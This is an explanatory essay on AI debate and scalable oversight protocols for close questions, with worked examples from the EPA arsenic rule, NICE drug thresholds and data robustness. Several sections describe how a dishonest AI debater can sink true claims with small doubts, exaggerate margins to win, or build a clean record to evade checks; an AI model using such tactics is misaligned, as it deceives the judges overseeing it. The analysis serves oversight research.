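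No method with a single prover can work for every calculation if the share of lookups it checks shrinks toward zero as the calculations get longer. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this using calculations that look up answers in a completely random table, where each answer reveals nothing about the others. The limit holds even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds and the prover has limited computing power. The theorem comes from cryptographic work on short proofs about long chains of computation. Chen and colleagues explain that it matters here because the checker has to check every answer when a calculation's result depends on all of them being right. The written-out debate avoids this limit only because it has an honest opponent who can find the error.

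For robust calculations, the remaining question is how little work the checker needs to do. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which is easy to do to an AI system but impossible to do to a person. The checker saves the prover's state and restores it before each question, so the answer to one question cannot depend on the others. The guarantee fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere the checker doesn't restore.

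One test of the protocol used handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier in place of the human judge. The classifier was given six pixels at a time and named the right digit 59% of the time. The calculation being checked was a majority vote over its answers on between 256 and 67 million of these six-pixel samples from one image. However many samples were in the vote, the checker needed a median of 74 to 80 of them to push the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

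The number of checks stayed flat as the vote grew because the margin, the share of votes that would have to change to flip the result, stayed flat too. The margin was about 30% in a typical case, and Guan and colleagues had selected 50 images where it was at least an eighth in the smallest vote. By their formula, a margin of 1% would take about 2,800 checks and a margin of 0.1% about 28,000, whether the vote has a million glimpses or a billion.

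They also point out that for a plain majority the checker could skip the prover and sample about as many votes itself. That is true at a margin of 30 points but not near 50%. To tell a 51% majority from a minority with 95% confidence, an unaided checker needs about 6,800 random votes, because it has to estimate the share precisely. If the prover has fixed a list of all the votes, about 300 random checks are enough. When the list shows 51% but the true share is at most 50%, at least 1% of the entries are false, and finding one exposes the list. The list therefore saves more checks as the vote gets closer, although the number needed still grows without limit as the margin shrinks.

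### Judgements with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues show that a single check is enough in one special case, where the answers come from a polynomial of low degree. This holds even if one false answer would flip the result. The prover encodes its list of questions as one polynomial and its list of answers as another, and commits to both. The checker then picks a random point, which gives it a question and the prover's answer, and looks up the true answer. Two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points, so a prover who has falsified even one answer will almost certainly give a wrong value at the random point. The method relies on cryptography, so it works only against provers with limited computing power.

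A standard method can extend a database into such a polynomial. However, the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, so a trusted party has to compute it. Human judgement is harder still to handle, because the random point usually lies between real questions, and a judge can't answer a question halfway between "is this paper sound?" and "is that paper sound?" Chen and colleagues see their result as a first step towards handling judgements that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but they leave that case open.

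## Why a true but close claim can also lose

The checks counted so far protect the judge from a lying prover. An honest prover needs protection too, because the challenger may lie. On a close question, a challenger can defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on each sub-claim, even when every sub-claim is true.

### Points for wrong probabilities

The attack is easiest to see in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The challenger assigns probabilities to the sub-claims instead of having to find the false one, and the prover says which probabilities are wrong and in which direction. The game is zero-sum.

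1. The prover answers the question, and the challenger gives a probability that the claim is true. The more probability the challenger puts on the prover's answer, the larger the prover's starting reward.
2. The prover says whether the latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then divides the claim into sub-claims, and the challenger gives a probability for each.
3. A random draw from these probabilities decides which sub-claims count as true, and the fixed rule turns them into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If the prover said "too low", it earns the verdict minus the challenger's earlier probability, which may be a negative number.
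4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the next round starts from the challenger's probability for it.
5. After the last division, the judge's answer takes the place of the random draw.

The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ is the highest sensitivity the organisers allow. The last bet counts in full, the one before it is multiplied by 1/ρ, and with d divisions the starting reward is multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1). This growth offsets the way errors can shrink when a claim is divided. If the argument's sensitivity is within the limit and the challenger's figure for a claim is off by some amount, its figure for at least one sub-claim must be off by at least 1/ρ of that amount. The next bet is worth ρ times as much, so the challenger cannot reduce the penalty for a lie by passing it down to the sub-claims.

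Suppose the limit is 4, the judge can check a paper directly, and 66 of the 99 papers support the treatment. An honest challenger puts the claim at 100%, and the prover collects the starting reward of 1/16, or about 0.06. A dishonest challenger puts the claim at 0% to avoid losing this. To be consistent, it has to say that 17 of the 66 papers fail, which leaves the 66 at 74% on average. The prover picks one of them, says "too low", and earns 0.26 when the judge finds the paper sound, so the challenger loses about four times as much as it would have by being honest.

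Now suppose the true count is 50. The challenger again puts the claim at 0%, and this time it can use the worst case for a count of 50, in which exactly one unknown paper is unsound. It gives each paper a 98% chance of being sound instead of 100%, an error of only 0.02, but the random draw always reverses the conclusion. The result of the draw matches the challenger's 0%, so the prover earns only 0.02 from the judge, a third of what it would have earned against an honest challenger. If each paper's soundness depended on another 50-to-49 vote, the error would shrink to 0.0004, and the prover would earn about a fortieth of what it would against an honest challenger.

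Raising the limit to 50 fixes the one-level case, because the starting reward drops to 0.0004 while the penalty for lying stays at 0.02. But with three levels, the starting reward would be one part in 6.25 million. An honest challenger's probabilities would have to be precise on that scale to stop a lying prover from profiting, and in the proof the challenger's computation grows with the square of the precision.

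### Completeness and soundness

In debate theory, a protocol should be complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true answer can win, and sound, meaning that a prover with a false answer loses, or at least gains less than an honest one would. Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments for completeness but not for soundness, and the 50 papers show why.

If the true count is 49 and the prover claims 50, the challenger knows that one paper is bad but cannot find out which. Its best honest answer is to give each of the 50 a probability of 98%, which is what the dishonest challenger said when all 50 were sound. A prover who picks a paper at random and says "too low" gains 0.02 in 49 cases out of 50 and loses 0.98 in the other, so it earns nothing on average. In a single debate, the two situations look the same 98% of the time. Any rule that punished the dishonest challenger for answering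 98% when the claim is true would also punish the honest challenger for giving that answer when the claim is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to protect the judge from the false claim. They prove that for any prover there is a challenger with somewhat more computing power whose probabilities the prover cannot tell from the truth, no matter how unstable the argument is. Brown-Cohen and Irving say stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. The challenger has to represent a probability for every combination of answers, and 99 sub-claims have about 6 × 10^29 combinations, so the theory assumes that each division has only a few sub-claims.

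### When neither answer can win

In Li and colleagues' protocol, the challenger does not need to invent doubts. If the limit is 4 and the true count is 50, an honest prover who answers "yes" loses at once because its argument is too sensitive, and so does a prover who answers "no" and marks 49 papers.

A loss for "yes" is therefore not evidence for "no". The completeness theorem guarantees the honest prover a win only if some way of dividing the question stays within the limit at every step, and no such division exists for a 50-to-49 count. To find out whether a question is too close, organisers have to run the debate once for each answer. If both answers lose, the debate has in effect produced no answer.

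A single debate can do worse than that, because the rules reward exaggeration. The prover can answer "yes" and mark 66 papers as supportive, which brings ρ down to 3.9. Sixteen of the marks are false, so the challenger hits a false one 24% of the time and the prover wins the other 76%. A prover who answers "no" can mark 66 papers as unsupportive, 17 of them falsely, and win 74% of the time. An honest prover never wins. The theorem that honesty is the best strategy does not apply, because it assumes that an honest argument within the limit exists. Repeating the debate a dozen times exposes either exaggeration with more than 95% probability, so the organisers still end up without an answer. But a prover trained on single debates about close questions would learn to overstate its margins.

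### Whether delicate arguments deserve suspicion

Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural. If people make a fuzzy judgement at each step, they argue, we should be very suspicious of a conclusion that one changed judgement would reverse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the restriction to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the result still holds. Researchers usually write cautiously about a meta-analysis that depends on a single study, and few people would call that a defect of the method.

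Beth Barnes, who ran the human debates of 2020, doubts that this addresses the main problem. In the discussion under the 2025 post, she wrote that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because a protocol can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to accept the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the new protocol could handle the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau suggested that the result should still change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, since few of them had seen obfuscation as a completeness problem.

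Experts often have good reason to believe the honest arguments at stake. Barnes and Christiano argued that experts can be justified in 90% confidence far more often than they can write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes hopes for a protocol that distinguishes cases where the debaters would know which branch held a flaw, if there was one, from cases where they would not. This would help with the 50 papers, because if both debaters have read every paper closely, a challenger who claims 2% doubt about each is feigning ignorance. Current rules give the prover no way to exploit this.

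Li and colleagues' defence is hard to fault when judgements are as fuzzy as they assume, because then a full recount would not settle the question either. Like Chen and colleagues' similar argument, it is much weaker for ballots and exact proofs.

### Judges who make mistakes

The theory so far treats the judge's answer as the truth. But if the judge is the careful reader who misjudges one paper in twenty, and the true count is 50, even a full recount finds the right majority only about 58% of the time.

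More readers help if they make their mistakes independently. If three people read every paper and the majority decides on each one, the final answer is right about 77% of the time. With five readers it is right about 95% of the time, but this takes 495 judgements for a question about 99 papers.

Judge errors also make the number of checks needed grow faster as the margin narrows. When the judge never errs, one rejected paper is enough to expose a lie. A prover who falsely claims a majority of 1/2 + δ must have made false marks on a share of about 2δ, so the number of checks needed grows as 1/δ. When the judge errs 5% of the time, it rejects 5% of an honest prover's papers, and a lying prover's rejection rate is only about 1.8δ higher. The organisers then have to tell these two rates apart. Chance variation in a rate shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, so halving the gap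 between the rates takes four times as many checks. Close to the threshold, the number therefore grows as 1/δ².

The table gives the number of checks for a one-level debate about a very large set of papers. In the last column, an honest prover passes 95% of the time and a lying one fails 95% of the time.

| Share marked true | Checks if the judge never errs | Checks if the judge errs 5% of the time |
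|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 46 |
| 55% | 32 | 125 |
| 51% | 152 | 1,900 |
| 50.1% | 1,500 | 162,000 |

These figures apply when the organisers know the judge's error rate exactly. If they know only that it lies between 4% and 6%, no number of checks can settle a claim of 51%, because a judge with a 6% error rate rejects 6% of an honest prover's papers, while a judge with a 4% error rate may reject only 5.8% of a liar's.

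### Human debates over a few percentage points

This problem came up in the 2020 experiments, in which human debaters argued over physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano first hired judges from an online service, but many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They then accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

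The debaters stated probabilities, and a scoring rule rewarded accuracy. Simply picking the debater who looked more accurate as the winner would have encouraged overconfidence. If a statement has a 98% chance of being true, then 98% of the time a dishonest debater who says 99.99% will look more accurate than an honest one who says 98%.

In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out in part, the largest disagreement over any final statement was whether it was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true. That is a small difference for a judge to resolve, but if an argument depends on thirty independent statements that are each 96% likely, it has only a 29% chance of being right. A dishonest debater can therefore reject the conclusion while granting that each statement is very likely true.

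The scoring rule also explains why the judge had to be so confident. Suppose the honest debater gives a true statement 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic rule, the honest debater gains very little if the statement is true and loses a lot if it is false. The judge has to be about 98.9% sure of the statement before the honest debater comes out ahead. In a debate about icebergs, Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular statement, and would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. Barnes later said the honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

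### AI judges and near-equal answers

AI judges have the same trouble when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order. When GPT-5.4-mini judged which of two school texts was easier to understand, it gave the same verdict both times for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the human ratings, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. When its verdict changed, it had almost always picked whichever came first for school texts and whichever came second for student essays.

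Brocai and Becker explain this with a model that gives each text a strength. The chance that one text beats another depends on the gap between their strengths. A gap of 3 gives the stronger text a 95% chance of winning, and a gap of 0.1 gives it 52.5%. They argue that inconsistent verdicts on close pairs do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts, because the errors average out. That doesn't help with a knife-edge question, where the close pair is the only comparison.

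Making a judge choose between two answers can reveal differences that separate scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that when GPT-5 scored answers one at a time, it tied about two thirds of the pairs. When it compared two answers directly, ties almost disappeared, and its accuracy ranged from 66.3% on the smallest quality gaps to 94.1% on the largest. But a forced choice can also look more decisive than it is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models judged answers to 29 tasks 50 times each, and often picked a winner when their own average scores showed little difference between the answers.

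A judge can also fail on a question that is not close. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested AI debates about code and logic puzzles with weaker AI judges. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings. In one of the failures, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero. The judge dismissed the objection after writing a table of checks that described a special case the program did not contain. One line of tracing would have revealed the mistake, so more rounds of debate would not have made up for the judge's failure to check.

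### More evidence for each sub-claim

The obvious remedy for unreliable judgements is to collect more of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this for every question put to the judge in their majority-vote proof that stable arguments exist, which follows John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Each piece of evidence must be very likely to give the right answer whatever the other pieces show, and the number of pieces needed per question grows exponentially with the depth.

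In the small example above, five readers raised the chance of a correct recount from 58% to 95%, but extra readers help an honest prover much less against a dishonest challenger. Suppose five pieces of evidence support each of the 50 papers, and a majority of the five decides whether the paper counts. The challenger can claim that three of the five pieces fail together for one unknown paper. That would still reverse the conclusion, but each piece would have only a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so the lie is harder to detect than it was at 2%.

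Pieces of honest evidence are often correlated too. Papers reuse the same data, and several copies of one AI model are likely to misread a paper in the same way. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among AI judges gained little because the judges' errors were correlated. Under the formula it uses, if each judge is right two times in three and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, a jury of three is right 70% of the time. Adding more judges never raises this above 75%, whereas the accuracy of independent judges of the same quality would approach 100%.

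The limit matters a lot when one misjudged paper decides the result. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* uses a standard inequality to find the worst outcome consistent with a given error rate and correlation. If readers err 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the majority could still misjudge 2.3% of papers, however many readers there are. On the 50-to-49 question, an unlimited number of such readers could be right only about 64% of the time, compared with 58% for one reader.

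Shared errors also undermine the claim that unstable arguments reduce only a debate's usefulness. If most of the evidence is wrong, an honest prover who follows the voting rule will defend a false answer and win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say independence is necessary for safety whenever a debate relies on voting, and that the protocol cannot check it, so the judge has to establish it some other way. The post on correlated evidence suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and refusing to rely on votes when the worst case is too bad, but it concedes that a patient prover could build a clean record first.

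## Close weighing of costs and benefits

To decide whether a project is worth doing, an analyst usually subtracts the total costs from the total benefits and checks whether the difference is above zero. The analyst may know both totals fairly well and still know almost nothing about the difference.

### Subtracting two uncertain totals

Suppose a project has estimated benefits of 100 ± 30 and estimated costs of 95 ± 20. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, so the truth lies within that distance of the estimate about two times in three. The net benefit is 5. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

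√(30² + 20²) = √1300 ≈ 36

The net benefit is therefore 5 ± 36. The separate errors are 30% of the benefits and 21% of the costs, but the combined error is more than seven times the net benefit. If the errors follow a bell curve, the project has about a 55% chance of doing more good than harm.

To be 95% sure that a net of 5 is positive, the analyst would have to cut the error from 36 to about 3. If the errors come from sampling, this would take about 140 times as much data.

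Errors that the two totals share affect the net benefit less because they partly cancel. For example, if both totals depend on how many households the project will reach, an overcount raises both. A correlation of 0.9 between the errors would cut the error in the net benefit to about 15. Even then, the chance that the net benefit is positive would be only 63%.

### Arsenic in American drinking water

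In January 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre. A 1996 law required the agency to determine whether the benefits of the strictest feasible limit, which for arsenic was 3 micrograms per litre, justified its costs. If they did not, the agency could choose a looser limit.

EPA expected about 3,400 of the country's 74,000 affected water systems to need new treatment. It estimated that this would prevent 37 to 56 cases of bladder and lung cancer a year, including 21 to 30 deaths. It valued each death prevented at $6.1 million, based on the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. For each non-fatal cancer it used $607,000, the amount people would pay to avoid chronic bronchitis, because it had no such figure for cancer. EPA estimated the total benefits at $140 million to $198 million a year.

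The yearly costs depended on the interest rate used to spread the price of the new equipment over time. They were $180 million at 3%, the rate EPA preferred, and $206 million at 7%, the rate the White House budget office preferred. The net benefit therefore lay between −$66 million and +$17 million, and was positive only with the higher benefit estimate and the lower interest rate.

The law did not require the quantified benefits to exceed the costs. EPA also considered benefits it could not quantify, including fewer cases of skin cancer, liver cancer and heart disease, and decided that the benefits justified the costs.

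### Assumptions that change the sign

The cancer estimates came from villages in Taiwan where people drank water with far more arsenic than American tap water contains. To apply them to the United States, EPA needed a dose-response curve, which gives the risk at each level of exposure. If the curve is a straight line, a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, but if risk rises with the square of the dose, it carries only a hundredth. The National Research Council had advised in 1999 that the most plausible mechanisms predicted less risk at low doses than a straight line does, although it could not rule out a straight line. EPA made no adjustment because it lacked the data for one. Yet even in EPA's most favourable case, costs would have exceeded benefits if the benefits had been 9% lower.

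The villagers also cooked rice and sweet potatoes in the water, and their food contained about five times as much arsenic as American food. If more of their arsenic came from food and cooking, the raw figures overstate the danger of a glass of water. Adjusting for food and cooking reduces EPA's estimate of the risk to Americans at the new limit to about a quarter of its original size. EPA used the adjusted figures for its lower estimate of the benefits and the unadjusted ones for its upper estimate.

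The result depends just as much on the value assigned to a life. EPA noted that incomes had grown since the wage studies behind its $6.1 million figure, and that adjusting for this growth could raise the figure to $6.77 million. With the upper benefits estimate and a 7% interest rate, that change alone turns a loss of $8 million into a gain of $12 million. The legal scholar Richard Revesz had suggested that people might value avoiding a cancer death at twice the usual figure. Using that value would make the rule worthwhile in all four of EPA's main cases.

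Discounting, by contrast, reduces the estimated benefit. Cancer can take years to develop, so cleaner water may prevent deaths only much later, and economists usually count a future benefit as worth less than a present one. EPA's science advisers recommended in 2000 that the main analysis include this delay. EPA put it in a side calculation instead, saying that nobody knew how long the delay was, and tried 5, 10 and 20 years. Even in EPA's most favourable case, a delay of a little over three years would eliminate the net benefit.

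The table shows the net benefit in millions of dollars a year, calculated from EPA's counts and values. Delays apply only to the deaths.

| Assumptions | With the lower benefits | With the upper benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% interest, life worth $6.1m, no delay | −41 | +17 |
| The same, but 7% interest | −66 | −8 |
| 7% interest, life worth $6.77m, no delay | −52 | +12 |
| 3% interest, life worth $6.77m, 5-year delay | −46 | +9 |
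| 3% interest, life worth $6.77m, 20-year delay | −91 | −53 |
| First row, but costs 22% higher | −80 | −22 |
| First row, but life worth $12.2m | +89 | +199 |

The 22% is EPA's own estimate of how far the costs could exceed its central figure.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, went through the choices an analyst could reasonably make and found that the rule might save anywhere from 0 to 112 lives a year, with benefits of between $0 and $560 million. The abstract of his August 2001 draft gives the same range of benefits, but the introduction gives $10 million to $1.2 billion. Another economic analysis, *EPA's Arsenic Rule*, estimated that the costs would exceed the benefits by about $190 million a year, roughly what EPA expected the whole rule to cost.

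The Bush administration suspended the arsenic rule in the spring of 2001, and EPA asked three expert panels to review the science, the costs and the benefits again. The first question in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Arsenic Rule Benefits Analysis* was how to treat the delay between exposure and illness when the literature gave no figure for it. On 31 October 2001, EPA announced that the limit would stay at 10 micrograms per litre.

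### Dividing the claim in a debate

Suppose a prover claims that the measured benefits of the arsenic rule exceed its costs, and relies on EPA's most favourable case. The prover might first divide the claim into four sub-claims: the rule prevents 29.8 deaths a year, preventing each death is worth $6.1 million, preventing non-fatal cancers adds $15.7 million, and the rule costs at most $180.4 million. The prover needs all four. By the rule for weighted sums, the sensitivity is the total benefit divided by the margin between benefits and costs, or about 11.

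Some branches lead to statements that a judge can check. If the challenger disputes the number of water systems above the limit, the debate can end at a laboratory report for one town's water. If it disputes the price of a treatment plant, the judge can look at a supplier's quote.

The number of deaths is harder to check. It depends on how many people drink the water, how far their exposure falls, and how much risk each microgram carries. The risk estimate comes from Taiwan, where the records covered cancer deaths but not survivors. To estimate how many people fell ill, EPA had to assume what share of patients had died of the disease. Its upper estimate assumes that 80% of bladder cancer patients did. If all of them did, the upper net benefit falls from $17 million to about $5 million, and if only half did, it rises to about $55 million. EPA had no survival data for those villages at that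 time, so the judge would have no data to check the assumption against.

The debaters might also agree on every measurement and still disagree about the dose-response curve. Sunstein quotes a toxicology textbook in which models that all fit the evidence give low-dose risks differing by a factor of 70,000. A judge asked whether the risk follows a straight line below 50 micrograms can only guess or repeat the National Research Council's answer.

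A judge who sets the value of a life partly creates the fact in dispute. Li and colleagues take the judge's answers as given, but one sensible judge could value a life at $6.1 million and another at $6.77 million, and at 7% interest they would decide the case in opposite ways. More checking would show how much people disagree, but not which of them is right.

A dishonest challenger can defeat the rule with disagreements too small for a judge to settle, such as whether an estimate of cancer risk is 2% too high. If it lowers each of four factors on the benefit side by 2% and raises the costs by 2%, the benefits drop to $182 million, the costs rise to $184 million, and the rule fails.

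Sunstein thought that in court, a skilled lawyer for industry could plausibly attack almost any arsenic limit as too strict, and a skilled environmental lawyer could attack it as too lax. He advised judges to defer to the agency if it had been open and reasonable. That advice seems right for a debate between AI systems too, because if either side could win with good arguments, a win by one of them is weak evidence about what the limit should be.

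A debate could do better on a nearby question, such as whether the measured benefits justify the strictest feasible limit of 3 micrograms. EPA estimated a net loss of between $207 million and $578 million a year at that limit. Even the upper benefit estimate would have to be 42% higher to cover the lower cost estimate, so reducing each estimate by 2% would not change the answer. Doubling the value assigned to a life would put the answer in doubt again, but the debaters would at least know which sub-claim they were arguing about.

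### NICE's cutoff for new medicines

If a cutoff is fixed in advance, the judge does not have to put a price on health during the debate. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the health service in England should pay for. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of perfect health or an equivalent mix of longer and better life. NICE divides a medicine's extra cost over current care by the QALYs it adds, and compares the result with a standard range. In spring 2026 that range rose from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000, as NICE (2025) had announced the previous December.

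Suppose a medicine costs £24,000 more than current care and adds an estimated 0.75 QALYs. It then costs £32,000 per QALY, which is above the old upper limit and below the new one. If the true gain is 0.65 QALYs, the cost is about £37,000 per QALY and the medicine fails by either limit. If the gain is 0.85, the cost is about £28,000 per QALY and it passes by either limit. A difference of 0.1 QALYs is about five weeks of healthy life, and researchers often have to estimate the gain from a short trial and a questionnaire.

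The net benefit is still the QALYs gained from the medicine minus the QALYs other patients lose. At a cutoff of £30,000 per QALY, spending £24,000 on this medicine means other patients lose 0.8 QALYs, so the net is −0.05. At £35,000, they lose 0.69 and the net is +0.06.

NICE recommends about 70 medicines a year, or 91% of those it evaluates, and it expects the new range to add three to five a year. These figures imply about 77 evaluations and seven refusals a year, so the change affects roughly one decision in 20. If all the extra approvals were medicines NICE would otherwise have refused, about half of its refusals would be within £5,000 of the cutoff. But some may be medicines that companies would not have submitted under the old range.

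The switch to the new range can change an answer while the evidence stays the same. For borderline medicines already under review, the plan was for NICE to hold back refusals until the new range applied, then raise the highest cost the committee would accept by £5,000 without further discussion. NICE does not routinely reconsider medicines it refused earlier, so two medicines with identical evidence can get different answers because one company applied a year sooner.

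Even the published range leaves room for judgement. *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs* (Kievit, Ackermann and colleagues) examined 53 appraisals from the year before the change. Committees typically gave their limit as "around £20,000" or "around £30,000", or placed it towards one end of the range. Approximate limits are sensible when the estimates are rough, but they make it hard for a debate judge to say whether a medicine at £31,000 has passed.

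It is too early to measure what the new range has done. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds*, found that 4 of 12 recent approvals were at the upper end of the new range or above it, compared with 2 of 13 under the old one. Andrews and Macaulay, in *Have NICE's Increased Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds Improved Technology Appraisal Outcomes?*, found that the share of appraisals ending in a recommendation rose from 33% in 2025 to 42% in the first three months. That period would include medicines NICE had held back, so the rise may not last.

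Health economists dispute the cutoff itself. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should equal what the health service pays for a QALY elsewhere, which studies put at about £13,000. The paper attributes the increase in the cutoff to pressure from the US government and drug companies. At £13,000 per QALY, the £24,000 spent on the example medicine would have bought 1.85 QALYs for other patients, more than twice what the medicine adds, so the answer would clearly be no.

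### Toss-ups and the value of information

One response is that close decisions do not matter much. In 1981 two American physicians, Jerome Kassirer and Stephen Pauker, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that when a careful comparison of two treatments comes out nearly even, the choice is a toss-up. Doctor and patient need not agonise over it, they said, because they can expect to do about equally well either way. If this held for every knife-edge question, it would hardly matter that debate cannot settle them.

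A wrong choice does little harm when the two options really are nearly equal. If the project at the start of this section had a net benefit of 5 ± 1, rejecting it by mistake would cost about 5, on a project with benefits of 100. But the estimate was 5 ± 36. The true net benefit could easily be −40 or +50, so approving the project could lose 40 and rejecting it could forgo 50.

The value of information is how much better people would do, on average, if they learned the truth before choosing. Without further information, the best choice is to go ahead, which gains 5 on average. Someone who knew the truth would go ahead only when the net was positive. They would gain about 31 on average in the 55% of cases where they went ahead, and nothing in the other 45%. Their overall average gain is therefore about 17, so knowing the truth is worth 17 − 5 = 12, more than twice the apparent margin. Counting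 the losses they would avoid gives the same figure, because the project loses an average of 27 in 45% of cases.

| Net benefit | Chance that it is positive | Value of knowing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ± 1 | almost 100% | 0 |
| 5 ± 5 | 84% | 0.4 |
| 5 ± 10 | 69% | 2 |
| 5 ± 20 | 60% | 6 |
| 5 ± 36 | 55% | 12 |

The best estimate is 5 in every row, so an analyst who reports only that the options are nearly equal leaves out the size of the error, which determines whether the choice matters. With an error of 1, the true difference is almost certainly less than 10 in either direction. With an error of 36, the chance of that is only 22%, so the two options are probably far apart and nobody knows which is better.

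For arsenic, the answer depends on whose range of benefits one believes. Suppose the costs are $180 million and every value in EPA's range of measured benefits is equally likely. The best choice is then to reject the rule, but it is close to a toss-up, and knowing the true benefits would be worth only about $3 million a year. If instead every value in Sunstein's range of $0 to $560 million is equally likely, the best choice is to adopt the rule, and knowing the true benefits would be worth about $29 million a year. Treating all values as equally likely is crude, and Sunstein doubts that an agency can always attach probabilities to such a range. Even so, a choice that is nearly a toss-up on EPA's figures could be an expensive mistake on Sunstein's.

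The same problem affects NICE's borderline medicines. If £35,000 is the right cutoff, approving the example medicine by mistake does very little harm. If £13,000 is right, other patients lose about 1.1 QALYs for each patient treated, and these losses add up over many patients. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* quotes the health secretary's estimate that the government's new spending on medicines would be around £1 billion, while the economist Karl Claxton put the eventual yearly cost of the higher cutoff alone at about £5 billion. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to about 4,500 additional deaths elsewhere in the health service. The drug industry's trade body, however, estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the new range (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit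 from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

Information is worth more before a decision that is hard to reverse. US law requires any revised drinking water standard to protect health at least as well as the one it replaces, so EPA could tighten the arsenic limit later but could not relax it. Several commenters wanted an interim standard for this reason, and EPA replied that it had no authority to set one. But if EPA's estimates were right, each year of waiting at the old limit meant 21 to 30 deaths that the new one would have prevented.

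## Totals made of many small effects

Small errors can flip the result of a cost-benefit analysis, which compares two large totals. They can also flip the sign of a single total when thousands of small gains and losses nearly cancel. This can happen with questions about whether a loan programme raises average profits, which language model people prefer, and which candidate got more votes.

### How small effects cancel

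Suppose a programme reaches 10,000 households and leaves each of them $1 richer or $1 poorer. If the records show 5,005 gains and 4,995 losses, the total is a gain of $10. If five of the recorded gains were really losses, the total would be zero, and a sixth such mistake would make it negative. Those six could be any of the 5,005 households recorded as gaining, so a debater who suspects the total is wrong doesn't know which ones to check. By the majority formula, ρ is about 1,000. The $10 is also weak evidence about the programme, since a programme that had no effect would typically produce a total about $100 from zero by chance.

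Real gains differ in size, so a single household can decide whether the total is positive or negative. If one family gained $500 by opening a successful shop and the total is still $10, the other 9,999 households lost a combined $490. Nobody could have predicted which family would gain the $500, and a second trial might not include a family like that.

### Small averages and poorly known averages

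An average effect can be small compared with the differences between people and still be known precisely. The spread (standard deviation) measures how much individual effects differ. The standard error measures how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true average. It equals the spread divided by the square root of the number of people sampled, so it shrinks as a study grows even though the spread does not.

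Suppose the average gain is 2% of the spread and the gains follow a bell curve:

| People in the study | Standard error, as a share of the spread | Chance that the true average is positive | People whose removal would reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 74% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 98% | 72 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | almost 100% | 7,150 |

The sign is a knife-edge question with 1,000 people but is settled with a million, as long as the sample is random and the records are accurate. However, in every row, dropping the roughly 0.7% of people with the largest gains reverses the result. The sign found by a study of any size is therefore unreliable if the study could have missed those people, or if its findings will be applied to a slightly different population.

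The sensitivity ρ also stays the same as the study grows. By the rule for weighted sums, ρ is at most the sum of all the gains divided by the net total, and under the bell curve this ratio is about 20 in every row.

### Finding the points that decide a result

To find out whether a few data points decide a result, an analyst could repeat the analysis with each possible small group left out, but this is rarely feasible. With 400 data points, there are about a billion ways to drop four, and testing them all at one second each would take 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, found a shortcut that takes about as long as one extra analysis.

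The analyst supplies the data, the calculation that produces the result, the conclusion to test and the largest share of the data that can be dropped, often 1%. The conclusion might be that an effect is positive, or that it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 5% of the time. The calculation has to respond smoothly to small changes in how much each data point counts, as averages and most common kinds of regression do.

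Each data point starts with a weight of 1, and dropping it lowers the weight to 0. The method calculates how fast the result changes as the weight starts to fall, which is the point's influence score. It assumes this rate stays the same all the way to 0. It then sorts the scores and adds up the largest ones that push the result in the chosen direction.

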